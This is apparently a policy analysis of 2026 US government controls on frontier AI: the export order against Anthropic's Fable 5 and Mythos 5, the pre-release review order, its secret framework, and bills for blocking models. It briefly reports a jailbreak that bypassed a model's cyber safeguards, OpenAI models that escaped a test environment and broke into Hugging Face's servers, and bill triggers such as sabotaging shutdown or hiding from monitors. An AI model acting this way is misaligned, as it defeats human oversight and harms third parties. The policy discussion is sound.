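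Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic from Lutnick's letter: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives more detail. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will let government testers examine both the model and its safeguards before release. It will also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

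Anthropic trained a new filter that it says stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement still inconveniences users. Government testers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, it is awkward for Commerce, which had ordered the shutdown.

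### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote in the June 12 letter that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Other officials emphasised Anthropic's behaviour. A senior official accused it of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had brushed off the first warnings. David Sacks, an adviser who used to run the administration's AI policy, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

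Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the results the company had seen as minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could produce the same results, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, the order denied Chinese intelligence nothing that it could not get at home, at least for this bypass.

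Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was out of proportion to the findings. Fox Business, by contrast, reported that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. These accounts cannot both be right. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, found that it was still unclear in late July what the technical details were and whether any third party had validated them.

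A small bypass could still be a warning of larger ones. Anthropic itself thought that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that someone would eventually find one that unlocked a wide range of abilities. But this was already true on June 9, when officials let the release go ahead, and it is also true of other companies' models. Anthropic said that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". An official answered that other models did not reach the level of Mythos and so were not national security threats. That distinction is reasonable, because a bypass matters more when the model is more capable. It justifies special care with Mythos-class models, but whether it justified an immediate shutdown depends on how much the bypass had exposed.

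### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions, and neither fits easily. One concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals of every country. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had first followed the consultation and public notice procedure in the same statute.

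There is a more basic problem, which is that someone has to export something. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that Commerce might be controlling:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would reach foreign employees who handle them and not ordinary users.
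- Some outputs might count as controlled technology, if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyber attacks.
- Access to the running model is the most doubtful case, and it is what the order restricted.

Blocking all access in order to stop a few dangerous outputs makes sense only if the filters don't work, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they worked.

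For users inside the United States, the question is whether access counts as a "release" of technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that just being able to access a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable user sends a question to a server and gets an answer. That looks much more like using a cloud service, which BIS does not treat as an export, than like receiving source code.

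Commerce's best reply may be that distillation lets a rival extract some of the technology just by having access to the model. In response, the Harvard Law Review essay compares a model's answers to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If laborious extraction doesn't turn object code into a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should do so for a model's answers. This argument seems persuasive as law but less so as policy, because Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers use distillation to extract its models' abilities.

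Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was "published" software, which the regulations exempt. The essay calls this argument plausible, but it looks weaker, since Fable's users cannot download the model or pass it on. The government could instead have tried sanctions law, which already covers some cloud services to Russia. But that law forbids controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

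Lawyers disagree about whether the order as a whole is legal. Rozenshtein calls the government's authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The House's stalled bill on remote access gives some reason to doubt that existing law covers remote use, since the bill would have been largely unnecessary if export controls already applied.

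### A private letter and an unfinished lawsuit

The government never officially published the June 12 letter, which became public when Bloomberg printed it four days later. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The House members asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

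At a congressional hearing in July, covered by S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that it had not gone through a review by other departments, which he said the law does not require for such letters. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to cooperate voluntarily, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

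Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to the model and had built its platform around it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether access is an export, and Commerce can claim again that it is. Bernstein's encryption case also ended without a binding appeals ruling.

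Lutnick's June 30 letter reserves Commerce's right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter sets no criteria for this and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm represented Legion, so it is not neutral, but the criticism is accurate. The order did badly on the tests that the concentration argument suggests. Officials published no criteria and gave Anthropic no formal way to appeal, and nobody outside the government could check whether they treated similar models alike.

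### The Pentagon dispute and the suspicion of retaliation

Many people suspected that the order was a punishment, because the administration had already punished Anthropic once. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of that earlier punishment in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its contractual limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

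On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use emergency production powers to make it supply Claude without limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company and declared it a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American company.

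Anthropic sued on March 9 (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). On August 27 the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The Pentagon also kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic immediately afterwards, which is odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

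The ruling makes the suspicion reasonable, although it did not concern the June order. Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

Still, the evidence for a more innocent explanation is fairly good. The alarm came from one of Anthropic's largest investors and several other companies, not from the Pentagon. Intelligence officials had been worried about access to Mythos for weeks. The White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic since April, when Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, met Amodei, and both sides tried to keep the Pentagon fight separate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Bessent, who took Jassy's call, was seen as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Sacks and a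 White House official both denied any connection with the earlier dispute. The known terms of the settlement concern testing and security. They don't mention weapons or surveillance, which the government would probably have raised if it were still pursuing the Pentagon's dispute.

The most likely explanation is therefore that officials were truly alarmed and also on bad terms with Anthropic. They complained to Axios at length about the company's tone, and one source suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough to end the dispute. The feud probably made them less willing to take Anthropic's word that the problem was minor, and quicker to set a 90-minute deadline. This falls short of planned retaliation, but it is still worrying, because access to a model used around the world should not depend on whether officials like the developer's manners. Because the government published no reasons,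 outsiders also had no good way to tell whether the decision was vindictive.

### Effects on customers, allies and other developers

Customers lost the use of Fable 5 for nearly 19 days. The harm to them is hard to estimate. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Customers could also use Opus 4.8 instead, so their loss was the difference between the two models. The lasting harm may be uncertainty about whether models will stay available. Spencer Fane now advises companies to write contracts that cover the sudden loss of a model by government order, and to make sure they can switch to another.

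Security teams had more to lose, because Mythos 5 was meant for repairing important software. About 200 firms had access to some version of Mythos in early June. Axios reported, without giving a figure, that the shutdown had weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and if that included Mythos Preview, the shutdown did less harm. Foreign partners waited longer than American ones to regain access. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls on June 30, it had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations and was still discussing access for the others with the government.

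Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. At a meeting of the G7 countries on June 17, Amodei urged the leaders not to diverge in how they regulate AI. An order that treats a British hospital the same as Russian military intelligence makes denying access more harmful to the United States, which weakens the advantage argument. So far the European reaction consists of statements, and building a competitor to Anthropic would be much more expensive.

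The order had a quicker effect on OpenAI. On June 26, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The request was not an order like the one Anthropic had received, but by then every developer knew that refusing could lead to one. On June 13, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

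The claims about China are mostly predictions. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, said that anything that stops the development of technology would "leave the U.S. behind". A long ban may do that, but this one lasted less than three weeks and applied to finished models. Events in China during those weeks would be poor evidence for the claim. Any model a Chinese company released before July must have been largely complete before June 12, and a rise in Chinese developers' share prices would show only that investors expected the technology to catch up.

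Such an order could more plausibly slow American development by restricting foreign staff. From June 12 to June 26, Anthropic could not let its foreign employees use its best model without a licence, and it may have needed some of them to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control would make it very difficult for American companies to recruit foreign researchers, but two weeks was too short to test this. By October 6 Anthropic was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted security teams. The order therefore did not stop the model's development, although it may have delayed it slightly.

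## US government review of new models before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a government review of new frontier models before their release. The White House says the review is voluntary, but many critics call it a licensing system.

### Executive Order 14409

The order of June 2, 2026, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. It would work roughly like this:

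1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. The threshold comes from a classified benchmark of how good models are at cyber operations.
3. If the model is covered, the government gets access to it for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to any trusted partner.
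4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners, who get early access.
5. The developer releases the model to everyone else.

The order doesn't mention the last step. As Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, press reports of a 30-day wait before public release misread the text. The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and nothing limits how long the partners can then have it to themselves, so in theory the public might never get it.

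The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model would not count as covered on the grounds that it could help someone make a biological weapon or tended to escape its operators' control.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision rather than a civilian regulator. The NSA protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both. The order calls for limits on how the government may use a model during its 30 days but leaves the details to a later framework. That framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may keep the flaws it finds for its own operations.

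An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump put off signing the order in May because he feared it would get "in the way" of leading China, CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reports. Developers also disliked the wait, and Just Security cites press accounts that the cut to 30 days was critical in winning them over. The argument that review would slow the US in its race with China therefore shaped the order before anyone had tested a model under it. Ninety days would have been a large part of a US lead of four to seven months, though delaying a model's release does not necessarily delay development.

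Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Commerce's June 12 order against Anthropic did not strictly contradict this clause, although the Center for American Progress calls it a stark contradiction. Commerce acted under export law, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order containing Section 3(c) also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials kept waiting could not sue under it.

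### The GPT-5.6 preview

Officials began to control releases before they had finished any rules. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but on June 26 it instead began a preview with roughly 20 partners. That figure comes from *OpenAI wins Trump administration approval to broadly launch its GPT-5.6 models* (2026) by the trade site Shopifreaks, which credits Axios for its story.

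Companies seem to have proposed partners for early access, and officials seem to have approved them. OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, but Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first. Their account is supported by a later government list of withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The list includes messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest message is dated June 25, the day before the preview. The partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office.

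The Commerce Department's standards centre then tested the models. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given its approval, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after a 13-day preview.

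OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. The company had a commercial reason to say so, but its point about defenders counts against a policy meant to help them, since far more than 20 organisations have important software to repair.

Google said on July 21 that it had also shared a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, with the government before release. So the leading American developers were all dealing with officials about new models before the review had written rules.

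### Gold Eagle

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, about two weeks late.

A clearinghouse is useful because several companies may scan the same program with similar models and find the same flaws. Under the order, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the repairs. Project Glasswing had shown that checking and repairing flaws takes longer than finding them, so help is probably most needed with those two steps.

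The White House said that Gold Eagle had already started receiving reports, but it did not name any participants or publish the terms. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over the secrecy, notes that companies sharing information about cyber threats rely on a 2015 law to protect them from lawsuits, and that those protections were due to expire on September 30. A senior official admitted at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend the protections only to December 11, while the House bill did not extend them at all.

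### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the model-review framework on time, but declined to say what was in it. "Just because things are unclassified", an official told reporters, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

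Officials presented the framework to companies the next day. Attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Nobody could scan or photograph the document, so according to Axios even the companies that took part are essentially relying on memory.

The public knows about the framework only through people who were briefed on it. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but that it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". One source said the definition amounts to the government telling companies that they know when they are making a frontier model. The leading developers probably do know, but a company slightly behind them has a harder time telling whether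 its model is covered.

Officials want to review models that are nearly ready for release, and several offices will take part. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the access limit as applying to the developer's own staff. If so, it would affect the pace of development more than a late launch does, because developers increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones. It would also be one of the few American rules that cover a developer's internal use of its own models.

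A review shortly before release comes too late to prevent incidents during internal use, a problem that had just become urgent. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, although the European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

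The framework does not cover open-weight models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who champions open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing suggests that he may have secured the exclusion, but there is no direct evidence that he did. People familiar with the meeting told the Daily Signal that the government could add open models later.

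A voluntary American review could never have done much about Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that the framework depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and that "China doesn't care about that". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks excluding open-weight models could still help Chinese open-model companies, since their closed American competitors face a wait. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, concludes that the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Excluding American open-weight developers is harder to defend, because they do want the government's goodwill and could submit a model while it could still be held back.

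### The lawsuit over the documents

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, asked for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued four agencies on September 1. The group wanted the procedures, the names of the participants and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmark or the threshold for covered models. It argued that delay would make the information useless because officials apply the hidden rules again with every major release.

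The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

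| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security, the 2015 cyber law, privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 cyber law, confidential business information |

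The national security exemption protects only properly classified records, yet in August the White House official spoke as if the framework were unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or parts of it may always have been classified. If only parts were classified, the government would normally release the rest, but it says that no part can be released separately.

The government cited the second record as the only one on the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, but it is a draft from nine days before Trump signed the order. The final order names no statute that authorises the review. That matters a great deal if companies cannot refuse, but it may not matter much if the programme is truly voluntary, since officials can ask companies for favours without a statute.

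Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of November 6, so the framework was still secret more than three months after it was completed.

Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework. Critics who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy have made similar complaints. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal safety rules, says a rulebook that only tech companies have read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants much less regulation, expects the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Chris McGuire, who supports strict chip controls, called the secrecy baffling. Their agreement would probably end soon after publication, because some want to strengthen the review and others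 want to abolish it.

### Is the review voluntary?

The text of the order supports the White House's position that the framework is voluntary. No law requires a developer to submit a model, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the administration stresses this and presents the framework as a balance between American leadership in AI and protection against cyber attacks.

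Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, though he concedes that no single step created a licensing system. He thinks the order against Anthropic showed every developer what may happen to a company that says no, and that OpenAI's wait for permission formalised the practice of government approval. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, likewise calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

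A licensing system normally has a duty to apply, an official who can refuse and a penalty for going ahead anyway. Developers have no duty to apply here. Officials do seem able to refuse in practice, since OpenAI did not launch until they had agreed. The penalty would be another export order like the one against Anthropic, if the courts allowed it. The best test of these powers would be for a developer to turn down a request and release its model anyway, but none seems to have tried since June.

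Letting the government test a model is weak evidence of pressure, because Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's standards centre test models before release since 2024, as the James Madison Institute notes, well before anyone threatened them. Delaying a finished product is better evidence, and Altman called the GPT-5.6 delay "bad news" when he announced it. Calling the review "voluntary" is therefore accurate about the law and probably about most of the testing, but misleading about when a leading developer can release a closed model.

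Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* observes that smaller companies that officials did not brief may have to decide whether to opt in to terms they have never seen.

### Secret criteria and favoured partners

Critics apply the concentration argument to almost every part of the review. The threshold is classified, the framework is secret and the partners' names are confidential, so a company that fails to become a partner cannot find out why. Protect Democracy adds that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. Only the officials who made the decisions could compare them with one another.

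Early access is valuable because competitors don't have it. A bank that gets a powerful model a month early can repair its software while other banks remain exposed, and customers can't tell which kind of bank they use. Independent open-source programmers, whose code is part of a great many products, seem to have no way to become partners. The order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, but no one can check whether any of them have without the partners' names. It is also unclear whether allied governments can be partners, a question Conner (2026) raised in October in *The Many Open Questions*.

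Conner also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in, or secretly demanding changes to a model's output on politics. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, similarly worries that models could be held "hostage for political concessions". Nobody has shown that any of this has happened. But evidence would be hard to get under the present secrecy, and a federal judge has found that the same administration unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute.

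Just Security's essay explains why companies might accept a review that no law requires. It borrows the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how powerful states control others' access to important points in financial and information networks. A "Chokepoint State" is a government that organises itself around such points to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Access to frontier models could become another chokepoint. Officials would gain leverage over the whole market, while the leading developers would gain government protection for their position and a say in who gets access. The order invites only AI developers to help design the framework. On the day Trump signed it, OpenAI published its own proposals, which also implied a network of approved partners.

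The essay appeared in June, and later events support only part of it. Three leading developers commented on the draft framework, while most of the industry never saw it. But Anthropic had a worse summer than any of its competitors, and OpenAI complained in public, which companies don't usually do when an arrangement favours them. The fear that partners might keep a model to themselves indefinitely has not come true so far. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in preview, and by early September OpenAI had released Astra, the first model to reach the company's own highest threshold for cyber risk. A large company can still dislike the delays and gain from them if they hurt its smaller rivals more.

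It is uncertain whether the reviews favour large companies. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Large companies also know the rules and the officials, as Stan's article emphasises. But only the most capable closed models have to wait for review, while companies with weaker or open models can release them at any time, so the direct effect probably helps challengers slightly. The indirect effect could be larger if banks and government agencies start to treat the review as a government endorsement, but no sales figures support this prediction so far.

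### The case for the review

Supporters of the review start with cyber risk. They argue, as with Project Glasswing, that defenders need a head start on attackers. The Brennan Center (2026) has many questions about the order but sees it as a recognition that the government cannot remain uninvolved. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

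The government has 30 days, which it can use to test the model and fix its own systems. Most private repairs have to wait until partners get access, and that stage has no set length, so the total time for repairs is unclear. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, while Project Glasswing's partners were still working through a backlog of flaws after two months. A fixed limit on the partner stage would address the fear of indefinite control, but it might end the head start before defenders had finished their repairs. Officials could set a limit and allow extensions if they gave public reasons for each one.

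Supporters can also argue that there was no practical alternative at short notice. Trump signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Congress rarely legislates that fast, and rulemaking with public comment is also slow. The James Madison Institute replies that the government could have relied on the voluntary tests that Commerce's standards centre already ran. Those tests could have shown what a model can do, but testing alone does not get the model to hospitals and software companies before criminals have it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, credits the order with something more lasting, a government benchmark for telling when a model has become dangerous, which any later mandatory system would need.

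Some of the secrecy is also reasonable. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published benchmark, and thieves could use a list of partners to work out where to look for a powerful hacking tool. Neither reason justifies keeping the general procedure, the criteria for choosing partners or the legal basis secret. Officials had to improvise in June, but by the end of October they had had nearly three months to prepare a public version of a seven-page document.

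## Proposals to set the power to block a model in law

Congress has never passed a law on when the government may take an AI model off the market. Officials used export law for that purpose in June 2026, and their unpublished review framework depends on companies' agreement. Several proposals would replace these improvised methods with a power defined in law. They differ most on whether an official may block a model before a judge has seen the evidence.

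Members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on July 23, 2026, each with one Republican and one Democratic sponsor. They are the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress. Politico published it on October 16, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress has proposed guardrails for any such law but has not drafted one.

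| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Conner's guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a block | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown | Foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale | Risk to national security, not defined |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal court, at Commerce's request | The executive branch |
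| Proof needed | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Determination that an incident occurred | Commerce must persuade the court | Not specified |
| How long it lasts | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No limit | Not reported | "Temporary" |
| Where the developer can appeal | Commerce, then a court once the order is final | Homeland Security, or an appeals court | A higher court, presumably | Courts, with a possible override by Congress |
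| Open-weight models | Covered, including modified copies | Apparently only if a large company hosts them | Not reported | Covered |

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency that would evaluate models by a standard process, treat all developers alike and have emergency remedies proportionate to the problem. He also wants the agency and allied governments to recognise each other's work, so that Britain, for example, could accept an American evaluation instead of repeating it.

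### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the withdrawn Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Secretary could act only if the danger comes from a model that helps someone develop or release a weapon, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's release, its further development or the developer's own use of it. Restricting development or internal use would slow AI progress directly, while delaying release may not.

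An order could be narrow, for instance barring only certain users or lasting only until the developer adds a particular safeguard. It would have to describe the danger, set a timeline for compliance and state what would end the restriction. Lutnick's letters to Anthropic included much less. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a copy of the order within three days and publish any final order, with redactions.

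The decision would still belong to one official, the Secretary. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, but could ignore the advice. A developer's first appeal would be a hearing before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks. But at that hearing the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and hand over the information behind the order.

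The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except for claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. Read literally, this exception would not help a company that accepted the law but thought a particular order was punishment for its public criticism. A judge found that kind of punishment in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Courts are reluctant to read laws as shutting out constitutional claims, but a company would have to litigate the point while its model was offline. Once an order is final, a judge can cancel it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. This test is fairly deferential, since the judge asks whether the decision was reasonable rather than making it afresh.

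The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes this procedure as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the president as well as Commerce, but the limit depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick justified the June 12 order by the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future Secretary could argue that export law still allows an order on that ground. Conner wants disclosure and court review "regardless of the authority used", which would cover such an order too.

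The bill deals with open-weight models better than the current framework, which leaves them out. An order would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acts together with it, but probably not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. Checks before publication therefore matter more for these models. A developer might have to publish a new report on a hosted model's risks before releasing its weights, or at the same time.

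### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under Lieu and Moran's bill, the government can act only after an incident. An incident qualifies if a model sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides what it is doing from a monitoring system, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Only the last of these requires harm, so the threshold for government action is in some ways much lower than the FRONTIER Act's.

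The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, from suspending a few accounts to a complete shutdown. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The developer can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It could therefore reach a judge much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the order has no expiry date and stays in force while the request for reconsideration is pending.

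The two bills differ in how they would treat an escape like the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that under the FRONTIER Act a developer must report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but officials can block a model only if they expect a catastrophe. They might therefore learn of an escape and have no power to act on it. The Kill Switch Act would let them act on a loss of control, but it excludes events during structured testing. Lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion covers a model that escaped from a test into someone else's servers.

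Vague definitions are a practical problem for both bills. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable incident is still unsettled. The Kill Switch Act gives the department responsible for that law 90 days to write its first rules on AI shutdowns.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court before it could block a model, and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy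 group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's experience of a "capricious executive branch", and the company plainly had commercial reasons to make blocking difficult. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reprints a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft's basic idea. Cimino said that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power could be abused, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and Cimino said it would keep discussing the standard for blocking.

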